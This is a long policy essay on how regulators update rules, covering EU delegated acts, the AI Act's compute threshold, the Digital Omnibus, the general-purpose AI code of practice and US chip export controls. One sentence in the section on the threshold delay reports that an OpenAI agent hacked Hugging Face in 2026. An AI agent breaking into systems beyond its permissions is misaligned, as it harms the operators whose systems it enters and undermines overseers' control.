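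Even a trigger that works on time can impose an outdated requirement. In 2007 Congress chose 45 lumens per watt as the minimum for light bulbs, and by 2020 ordinary LED bulbs produced about twice that. An AI safeguard chosen years in advance could become outdated much faster, so the regulator would also need the power to strengthen it before the trigger is met.

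## EU delegated acts before the AI Act: vetoes, courts and lobbying

The European Commission can update many EU laws by delegated act, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act relies on this procedure too. By the time the Act took effect in August 2024, the Commission had sent Parliament more than 1,700 delegated acts on other subjects.

### What Article 290 allows

Under Article 290 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), a law that delegates power to the Commission must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power, and it can't delegate the essential elements of the law itself. The treaty doesn't say which elements are essential, so courts have had to decide. In a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice ruled that legislators cannot delegate provisions that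 require political choices, such as weighing conflicting interests.

The Commission consults experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then usually have two months to object, according to EUR-Lex's *Delegated acts*, and many laws let them extend this by another two. They can object for any reason, but they have to accept or reject the whole act.

Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, so an abstention or an absence helps the Commission as much as a vote in its favor. The Council needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A law can also let either body revoke the Commission's power, by the same majorities.

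Implementing acts, under Article 291, set uniform conditions for applying a law and may not amend or supplement it. Committees of national officials supervise them. Parliament can declare that an implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers but cannot veto it.

### How often legislators object

Kaeding and Stack found very few vetoes between 2006, when legislators first gained this power, and 2016. They looked at every attempt that reached a vote, including those that failed. Parliament vetoed 13 measures, less than 0.8% of those it received. Five were delegated acts, and eight came under an older committee procedure that delegated acts have partly replaced. The Council vetoed 14 measures, including two delegated acts, and the study gives its veto rate as 0.2%. The two percentages must use different totals, since the numbers of vetoes are almost equal.

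Most attempts in the European Parliament to veto a delegated act fail. Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, examined 545 delegated acts that the Commission submitted between December 2009 and April 2017. Members of Parliament considered objecting to 33 of them. Sixteen of these proposed objections failed in committee, 11 failed in the full Parliament, and six became vetoes.

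More recent figures come from the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, which covers the term from July 2019 to July 2024. Parliament received 166 delegated acts in the term that ended in 2014, 646 in the 2014–2019 term and 901 in the 2019–2024 term. It objected to 16 of these 1,713 acts, or 0.9%. An earlier Parliament report counted ten objections by 2019, so the other six came in the latest term, when members also voted down 15 proposed objections. The share of acts that Parliament blocked fell from 1.2% before the 2019 election to 0.7% afterward.

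Several of the successful objections sought a stricter rule. In 2015, Parliament rejected an act that would have extended an exemption for cadmium, a toxic metal, in lighting and displays. In 2016, it rejected another that it thought allowed too much sugar in baby food. In 2024, it objected to a definition that would have counted a food ingredient as a nanomaterial only if at least half of its particles were smaller than 100 nanometers. According to Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, the EU's food safety agency had recommended considering a lower threshold, such as 10%. Parliament could reject the 50% threshold but could not change it to 10%.

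### Why vetoes are rare

One explanation is that the Commission makes concessions before a vote. Kaeding and Stack compare the Commission with US agencies, which faced a similar veto from Congress for nearly 50 years, until the Supreme Court struck it down in 1983. Congress rarely used its veto, partly because agencies preferred negotiating to a public defeat. The Commission has similar reasons to negotiate, since voters do not elect it directly and it must keep working with the same legislators. Kaeding describes two cases under the older procedure, on animal testing and seat belts for children in aircraft. In both, parliamentary committees drafted objections and withdrew them after the Commission promised changes in a later revision.

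The other explanation is that objecting takes too much work. A member has to understand a technical text, win over a committee, get the objection onto the agenda and then find a majority of the whole Parliament, normally within four months and with few staff. Parliament also complains that the Commission often adopts acts late and then asks it to declare in advance that it won't object, so that the acts can take effect sooner. Parliament made 36 such declarations on delegated acts in the 2019–2024 term.

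Both explanations are probably true, and researchers can't tell from the number of vetoes which matters more. The change of procedure offers a small clue. Under the older procedure, legislators could veto a measure on only three legal grounds, whereas they can object to a delegated act for any reason. If this restriction had been the main obstacle, vetoes should have become much more common, but Kaeding found little change. To measure how far the Commission gives way, researchers would have to compare early drafts with final acts and find out who asked for each change, but much of this bargaining takes place in private.

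Private bargaining also gives lobbyists an opening. Members of Parliament who lack the time to study an act often depend on interest groups that have followed the subject for years, and Kaeding describes Parliament as a "transmission mechanism" for these groups' views. A company may need to persuade only a few influential members, who can then ask the Commission for a change without a public vote.

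### Gas and nuclear power as green investments

In June 2020 the EU passed the Taxonomy Regulation, which sets out when investors can call an economic activity environmentally sustainable. Legislators could not agree on nuclear power, so they left the question open and had the Commission write the detailed criteria. On 9 March 2022 the Commission adopted a delegated act that let some gas and nuclear projects qualify, subject to conditions and time limits. Enerdata's *EU Court upholds nuclear and gas green label, rejects Austria's challenge* (2025) reports that the Commission acted under pressure from countries including France, Poland and Romania.

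Two parliamentary committees backed an objection, but the full Parliament rejected it on 6 July 2022. The European Parliament's *Taxonomy* (2022) records 278 votes for the objection and 328 against, with 33 abstentions. The objection needed 353 votes, but it would also have lost under a simple majority. NEI Magazine noted that 20 governments would have had to reject the act in the Council. The Council did not reject it, and the act has applied since January 2023.

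Some of the act's opponents argued that the Commission should never have had this decision to make. *The 'Taxonomy Delegated Act'* (Repasi, 2022) relies on the 2012 ruling about political choices. Repasi, a law professor and member of Parliament who voted to object, points out that Germany was abandoning nuclear power while France and the Netherlands planned new plants. Repasi argues that such wide disagreement shows the choice was political and belonged to the legislators. A right to object is a poor substitute for legislating, because members can't amend a delegated act or approve only part of it. They could do both with an ordinary bill, and a majority of those voting would often be enough to pass it.

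Austria lost its case against the Commission on 10 September 2025, when the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that the Commission was entitled to find that some gas and nuclear activities can contribute substantially to limiting climate change (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Austria's action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas*, 2025). EREF (2025), a renewable energy federation whose members compete with gas and nuclear power, called the ruling "a blank cheque" and complained that the Commission could now use delegated acts for politically sensitive measures.

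The history of the Taxonomy Regulation supports both sides. Legislators knowingly left the nuclear question to the Commission, so the Commission did not take a power it hadn't been given. But they did so because they couldn't agree, which is fairly good evidence that the question was political. The ruling suggests that courts will give the Commission considerable room when a law's wording covers the subject, even if the subject is divisive.

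### Diesel cars and the margin of error

The EU's Euro 6 standard, which legislators set in 2007, limits diesel cars to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometer. These gases irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. Cars met the limit in the laboratory but emitted about four times as much on the road. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them.

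The Commission was already preparing a road test. Because portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, the test would multiply the legal limit by a "conformity factor". Carmakers asked for a high factor and more time, and governments of countries with large car industries supported them. On 28 October 2015 a committee of national officials approved higher factors than the Commission had first proposed.

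| Stage | Commission's first proposal | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.6 (128 mg/km) | 2.1 (168 mg/km), for new models from September 2017 |
| Second | about 1.2 (96 mg/km) | 1.5 (120 mg/km), for new models from January 2020 |

The road test was still an improvement, since carmakers had not previously had to meet any limit on the road. But in the first stage, a car could emit more than twice the legal limit. Measurement error explained only part of that allowance, and the rest was meant to give manufacturers time to adapt. Some extra time was reasonable because engineers can't redesign an engine in a few months. Even so, this looks like regulatory capture, because the committee loosened both stages after lobbying by the industry whose cars had exceeded the limit on the road.

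The emissions law still used the older procedure, under which Parliament also needed a majority of all its members, or 376 votes, for a veto. Its environment committee proposed one in December 2015. Parliament postponed the vote, and in the meantime the Commission promised to review the factor every year. The veto failed on 3 February 2016, with 317 members voting for it, 323 against and 61 abstaining.

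The promised reviews are a rare public example of a concession that legislators won by threatening a veto, and they had some effect. The Commission lowered the second-stage factor to 1.43 in 2018 and later to 1.1 for new models from 2023. However, its own research center had published road measurements showing the problem in 2011, more than six years before the first binding road limit applied.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the General Court ruled in their favor, finding that the Commission had no power to loosen a limit that legislators had set. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment in January 2022. It found that the cities had no right to sue, so it never decided whether the Commission could loosen the limit in this way.

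Meanwhile, the Commission had asked legislators in 2019 to put the factors into the law itself. According to the European Parliament's mid-term report, talks on this proposal stalled because the Council insisted on implementing acts.

An AI law could have a similar weakness. Suppose legislators cap how often a model may help with dangerous requests. Whoever writes the test would choose the requests and the margin of error, and could make the limit much looser without changing the number in the law. Legislators could reduce the risk by putting a maximum margin of error in the law and requiring the regulator to publish the evidence for it.

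### A pigment and a rat study

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint, plastics and many other products. In September 2017, scientific advisers at the European Chemicals Agency concluded that it was a suspected carcinogen when inhaled as a fine powder. The Commission then needed support from a committee of national officials to classify it. Several governments had doubts, and the Commission repeatedly postponed a vote.

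In June 2019 legislators moved 64 older laws, including the one on chemical labels, to the newer procedures. The Commission no longer needed to win a committee vote, and it adopted the classification as a delegated act on 4 October 2019. Neither Parliament nor the Council blocked it. The classification applied from October 2021, about four years after the scientific opinion.

Companies that made or used the pigment sued, and on 23 November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification for two reasons. First, the advisers had made a mistake in assessing the main study, in which rats had inhaled large amounts of dust. If the dust overloads a rat's lungs, tumors may reveal little about the substance itself. To judge whether this had happened, the advisers used the density of individual particles. But the particles form clumps that are less dense, so the same weight of dust takes up more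 space in the lungs. Second, the law covers substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, whereas this hazard depended on the size, form and quantity of the particles.

France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals, agreeing that the advisers had not considered everything relevant to the study's reliability. The classification stayed in force during the appeals, so companies had to follow it for almost four years before the courts removed it.

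The judges found that the Commission had relied on a flawed scientific assessment, not that titanium dioxide was safe. Court review of this kind is a useful check on a regulator that can act without a vote, but the pigment and diesel cases suggest that it is easier to use against strict rules than against lax ones. The companies could sue over the pigment classification because it applied directly to their products, while the cities could not sue over the diesel rule, although their residents breathed the exhaust. National governments can always sue, as Austria did over gas and nuclear power, but they may not want to if their industries benefit from a lax rule.

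### Late acts and shelved ones

Few studies measure how long the Commission takes to use a delegated power, but individual cases vary widely. It adopted the gas and nuclear act 21 months after legislators passed the Taxonomy Regulation. A May 2012 law on biocides, which include disinfectants and insect repellents, gave the Commission until December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for defining endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. Adopting those criteria took three times as long as adopting the gas and nuclear act.

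The chemical industry attacked the early drafts, and the Commission paused to study the economic effects. Sweden sued over the delay. In December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, because nothing in the 2012 law let it wait for such a study. It still took the Commission another 21 months to adopt the criteria. It did so in September 2017, 63 months after the law and almost four years past the deadline.

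The Commission can also openly postpone measures. In October 2025 it announced that, of about 430 financial measures that various laws had called for, it would not adopt 115 before October 2027. It described these as non-essential and said it wanted to simplify the rules. Companies may welcome such delays, but the delays can also leave them unsure what a law requires. Squire Patton Boggs' *EU Green Deal Simplification Tracker* lists as delayed the due diligence guidelines that the Commission was supposed to publish in February 2025.

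Some of the shelved measures may well be unnecessary. But Parliament and the Council can't use their veto against delay, because they can only object to an act once the Commission has adopted it. They can go to court or pass a new law, but both take a long time. Companies that want to avoid a stricter rule may therefore find it easier to lobby for delay than for a weaker text, which legislators could still reject.

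### Who takes part before the vote

Article 290 treats Parliament and the Council almost equally. In *Assessing the Post-Lisbon European Union's System of Delegated Powers at Fifteen*, Hofmann, Coman-Kund and Xhaferri (2025) find that the Council still has the advantage in practice, because experts from national governments help shape the drafts. They also suggest that both institutions neglect their oversight of the Commission, which may leave it under too little control.

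Governments fought for this early role. When the Council of the European Union first objected to a delegated act, the main reason it gave was that the Commission had consulted experts poorly. In a 2016 agreement, the Commission promised to consult experts from every member state on each draft. Parliament gained the right to send its own experts to the meetings where this happens, but it rarely does, and those who attend are staff rather than elected members.

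The Council has also often pressed for implementing acts, which national officials supervise and Parliament can't veto. In 2019 the three institutions agreed on non-binding criteria for choosing between the two kinds of act, but the disputes continued. Parliament passed 50 resolutions against implementing acts in its 2019–2024 term, none of which bound the Commission.

The public has a weaker position than either institution. The Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of comments, but it allows itself exceptions, and outsiders cannot easily challenge its use of them. It did not hold the usual public consultation on the gas and nuclear act, though it did consult national governments and an expert advisory group, which criticized the draft. Hofmann and colleagues argue for procedural rules on consultation and access to documents that would apply across policy areas.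 Such rules would add some time to each act but would let people outside government comment while the Commission could still change the text.

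## The EU AI Act: what the Commission can update, and what it has updated

The AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to change several of its technical parts, including the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for the most advanced models. Governments and experts have pressed for a new threshold since at least July 2025, but it had not changed by late November 2026. Meanwhile, Parliament and the Council took less than eight months to change other parts of the Act through an ordinary law.

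When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it planned to regulate AI according to how it is used. The final law still bans a few uses and puts duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. But the kind of model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, can serve almost any purpose, so legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models (Carey, 2025, *Regulating Uncertainty*).

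Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

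### What can change and who decides

| Part of the rules | Who can change it | Veto for Parliament or the Council |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, benchmarks and indicators | Commission, by delegated act | Yes |
| List of high-risk uses | Commission, by delegated act | Yes |
| Systemic-risk status of a single model | Commission, by decision | No |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Experts and companies, with the Commission's AI Office | No |
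| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No |
| Bans, main duties and start dates | Parliament and the Council, by a new law | They decide themselves |

A model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and it can add benchmarks and indicators. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission judges when a change is necessary, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the article contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

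Article 7 gives the Commission less freedom to change the list of high-risk uses, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add a use within one of those areas if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed, but only legislators can add a ninth area. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection.

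That last condition resembles a mild anti-backsliding clause. Article 51(3) has no equivalent, so the Commission could raise the compute threshold without first showing that the newly exempt models were safe.

The Commission can also classify a single model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on a biology model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Several websites report that the Commission has designated particular models, but no Commission page confirms it.

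Designation could also cover models that are risky because they are popular. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, propose counting the people who interact directly with a model. A biased model with a very large number of users could do widespread harm even if its abilities were ordinary, and a compute threshold might not catch it.

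The Commission has even more freedom with its guidelines. In July 2025 it published guidance that treats 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose. This number affects how many companies have to comply, but the Commission can revise it without a delegated act. The guidance does not bind the courts, which ultimately decide what the Act means.

### The limits on delegated acts

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 97* reproduces the conditions for delegated acts under the AI Act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to an act, and either can extend this by another three, compared with the usual two months plus two. A change can take effect sooner if both institutions say they will not object.

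The Commission received most of these powers for five years from 1 August 2024. It must report on how it has used them at least nine months before the term ends. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, though acts already in force remain valid.

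As with other delegated powers, these safeguards help little if the Commission does nothing. Revoking the power would only rule out an update by that route.

### Why 10²⁵, and how many models exceed it

Legislators agreed on the threshold in December 2023. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, suggests that legislators wanted to cover models at least as capable as the best ones of the time. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice the threshold, to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023.

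Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models that probably exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that might. Its list stops around mid-2025, so the number is now higher. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

The count is approximate because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI often has to infer it from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Forecasts are even less precise. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would be above the threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their projections ranged from 25 to 2,007.

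### The campaign to raise the threshold

Most of the public pressure to use this power has been to loosen the rule. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (July 2025), Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who often warns about AI risks, also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. The Act already allows providers to argue, in exceptional cases, that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

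The Commission planned to brief governments on 18 September 2025 at the AI Board, where the member states are represented. But the Commission's list of board meetings shows none that month, and the next was on 24 October. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, and the official text online on 23 November 2026 still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

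If the Commission adopted a new threshold in early December 2026, the change would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if Parliament or the Council extended the deadline. Either date would be at least 20 months after governments' demands for a higher threshold became public.

#### The case for a higher number

The Act's definition supports raising the threshold. It ties systemic risk to matching the most advanced models, which a model at the level of GPT-4 no longer does. A fixed threshold therefore covers more models than legislators intended. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ FLOP because the current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

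Staffing is another reason. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each model on Epoch AI's list from the year before. A team this small would probably protect the public better by examining a few frontier models closely than by checking paperwork for dozens of weaker ones.

Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would have a large effect at first. Epoch AI gives compute estimates for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only two of those, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, are above 10²⁶. A few of the eight models without estimates might also be above it.

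But raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would help only briefly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. In its central projection, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months, which would cancel out the tenfold increase in the threshold. By the time a delegated act adopted now took effect, 10²⁶ might already cover more than the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues want to target.

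#### The case for caution

With better algorithms, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 could be much more capable than GPT-4, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would automatically exempt it. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run or let it use more computing power on each answer. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that both practices weaken the link between training compute and ability.

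They still recommend lowering the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower number would bring in many old models along with the few new ones that matter. The Commission could instead designate dangerous models below the threshold one by one. This is reasonable if the Commission notices those models in time, but the same small staff would have to find them.

A better approach might be to raise the compute threshold and add a capability test, which Article 51(3) allows. A model would then count as posing systemic risk if it used enough compute or did well enough on specified benchmarks. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticizes the Act's reliance on single-number thresholds as a departure from technological neutrality. Adding a second measure would partly meet that objection. However, in its February 2026 list, the Commission included criteria for systemic risk among the items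 it had deprioritized.

#### Whether this is capture

France and Germany had an industrial interest in the change. The only EU company on Epoch AI's list is Mistral, a French developer, with two models estimated at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt both models.

The evidence for capture is weak, though, because the Act's stated purpose and independent experts also support a higher threshold. The companies that wanted relief also had not obtained it 16 months after the campaign became public. Capture would be more plausible if the Commission chose a number that exempted one favored company and could not justify it on technical grounds.

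The Commission has not fully explained the delay. According to Bertuzzi, it preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital law. The first item on its 2026 priority list was a set of procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Raising the threshold might also have looked bad in the summer of 2026, because an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

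#### Ways to keep the number current

Erben and colleagues compare three methods. One is for the Commission to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at one-tenth of its size. This would avoid repeated arguments over the number, but developers would find it hard to plan, and a leading company could influence the threshold through what it disclosed. For example, it could announce an enormous training run to raise the threshold and free its own older models from the extra duties.

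Reviews at fixed intervals would be more predictable, and in their summary the researchers suggest two a year. Companies could still time their disclosures to influence a review. If Parliament or the Council also took the full six months of the Act's veto period, the next review would begin before the previous change had taken effect. The Commission would therefore have to set each number for the frontier it expected when the change took effect, rather than the one it had just measured.

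The researchers lean toward ongoing assessment by a permanent expert body, which could respond to sudden advances and build expertise over time. This approach would require more staff and could surprise companies with new duties. They suggest publishing projected ranges for future thresholds so that developers can plan training runs, which typically take two to six months.

### Standards that arrived late

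Many of the Act's duties are broad, so companies depend on technical standards for practical detail. A company that follows a harmonized standard, one that the EU has formally recognized, is legally presumed to meet the requirement it covers. In principle, the technical details can therefore change without a new law.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to produce standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026, 41 months after the request, they had published one harmonized standard, on how AI providers manage quality, and the rest were still in development.

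The Commission made the request more than a year before the final Act was published, so the standards bodies had to start work before the law was settled. The work is also hard because experts disagree about how to measure qualities such as fairness and robustness.

Carey points out that the Act leaves most of this work to industry and expert bodies. Companies can therefore help write the standards they must follow, and they may gain if the work runs late. The delay in the standards became an official reason for postponing the law, though this does not show that anyone caused the delay on purpose.

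### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal by early May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and both institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July.

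The main change was to delay the duties for high-risk AI. Those for the listed high-risk uses were pushed back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery were pushed back a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

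They also say that the changes do not reduce the Act's level of protection. But the delay seems to reduce it, since people whom employers or schools assess with high-risk AI will wait longer for the protections. The delay may still have been sensible, because companies would otherwise have had to comply before they or the authorities knew what compliance required.

The Commission had proposed a form of preset trigger. The duties would have started a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Legislators instead fixed those as the start dates. This gave companies certainty and stopped the Commission from influencing the start by deciding when the standards and support were ready. But the duties will not start early even if the standards are ready.

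#### Why legislators moved first

The Commission could not have made the main changes by delegated act. It can use delegated acts to change thresholds, lists and paperwork requirements, but not the dates when duties begin or the bans in Article 5.

Legislators also had a deadline. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that they intended to adopt the law before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk duties were due to start. If they did nothing, companies would face those duties without the promised standards. The Commission had no similar deadline for updating the compute threshold, so it could put off the decision while a few more models crossed the threshold each month.

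The Omnibus shows that the ordinary route can be nearly as fast as a delegated act when the institutions broadly agree. A delegated act could take six months after adoption if Parliament or the Council extended the veto period, on top of the time the Commission would need to draft it and consult on it. But the original AI Act took more than three years from proposal to legal force, and a bill that put new costs on powerful companies would probably move more slowly than one that postponed them, as the Omnibus did.

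#### Looser definitions and a new ban

Some changes narrowed the rules without altering the list of high-risk uses. The Omnibus rewrites the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Systems intended only for convenience, efficiency or assisting users no longer count, and the provider decides what a system is intended for. The old definition may have been too broad, but the change resembles how US officials redefined light bulbs and showerheads.

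The Omnibus also gives the Commission a new delegated power to limit certain AI Act duties for products where other EU laws offer equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt acts using this power by 2 August 2027, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and these acts may not reduce the overall level of protection. By contrast, legislators have still not set a date for reviewing the compute threshold.

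The Omnibus tightened one part of the Act considerably by banning "nudifier" systems, which make realistic intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Parliament had backed a ban on nudifier apps in March 2026, and the new prohibitions began to apply about eight months later, on 2 December. But the first widely known app of this kind appeared in 2019, so the response took more than seven years if counted from the first public warnings.

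The ban also covers general image tools if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with them and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. According to the law's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it. A provider may therefore have to do more as better safeguards become available, without a delegated act or new law. The drawback is that a company may not know whether its safeguards were adequate until a regulator or court decides.

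### The code of practice

Providers of general-purpose models had no harmonized standards to follow when their duties began in August 2025, and by October 2026 the Commission still had not requested any. It relied instead on a voluntary code of practice, which experts began drafting in autumn 2024 and finished in July 2025. The code missed the Act's deadline by about ten weeks, but work on it moved much faster than work on the standards.

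The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonized standard would.

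Independent experts chaired the drafting of the code, and about a thousand people and organizations took part, including academics, civil society groups and companies. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission had practical reasons for these workshops, since the providers knew the most about their models and the code would fail if none of them signed. But the workshops gave providers access that other participants lacked.

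Carey criticizes the Act for leaving private companies to decide much of what systemic risk means. The code also lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, although they must justify these to the AI Office. This makes the code adaptable, since a company can change its safeguards whenever it learns something new, but two companies could follow the same code and accept different levels of risk.

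Revising the code requires neither a delegated act nor a vote in Parliament. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate", especially as standards emerge. A taskforce of signatories already discusses how to apply the code, and on 17 July 2026 it discussed the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The companies that must follow the rules are therefore closely involved in interpreting them, and legislators cannot veto the result.

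A stricter code could also drive signatories away. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show compliance another way, which makes more work for the AI Office. The Commission placed codes of practice among the lower priorities on its 2026 list, so a major revision does not seem imminent. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models now, and the first one took as long as the first standard for high-risk systems, companies would still be relying on the code in 2030.

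## US controls on AI chips: rules rewritten by an agency

The US Commerce Department has changed its rules on AI chips more than ten times since October 2022, while the European Commission has not yet changed its compute threshold. Under the US rules, companies need a license to sell certain chips to China and some other countries. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of these chips, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. A Taiwanese manufacturer makes them, but the rules also apply to chips made abroad with American technology.

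### What the law allows

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the control list and issues licenses. The act contains no performance limit for chips, so the bureau can set one and change it by rulemaking.

The bureau also avoids most of the steps that slow other US agencies. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* exempts the bureau's export work from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. The bureau doesn't have to publish a proposal, consider comments or delay a rule's start, and companies can't challenge a rule in court through the ordinary procedure. They can still bring constitutional claims, but a lawsuit like the one that saved the 2001 air-conditioner standard would probably fail.

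This exemption is older than the 2018 act. ACUS, a federal agency that studies administrative procedure, noted that licensing decisions under the previous export law were "final and unreviewable". But according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, Congress intended the bureau to propose new controls for public comment "to the extent practicable". According to PolicyRisk's *Administrative Procedure*, the 2018 act requires advance notice to committees in both houses of Congress.

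The 2018 act also has a separate procedure for new technologies, which does include public comment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explains that the bureau did not use this procedure for the first chip limits because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It instead issued an interim final rule, which took effect before the public commented.

BIS received 43 comments and answered them a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Some commenters asked it to consult industry earlier. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which include company experts, and that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. The public could therefore comment only after the rule took effect, though some companies had a say earlier through the committees.

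### How the limit works

The main measure, now called total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. This multiplication puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale, so 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

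The October 2022 rule set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, or 4% over the limit. The rule covered a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and the A100's links ran at exactly 600.

Within weeks, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing score as the A100 but needed no license, because Nvidia had cut its link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links hinder the training of large models, since the chips constantly exchange results, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a newer Nvidia chip with similarly reduced links.

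In October 2023 the bureau said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped the link-speed condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a measure called performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip scoring at least 1,600 faced the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92.

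The density measure prevents buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer split an A100, which has an area of 826 square millimeters, into three equal chips. Each would score only 1,664, but its density would still be about 6.0 because its area would also be a third as large, so each would need a license.

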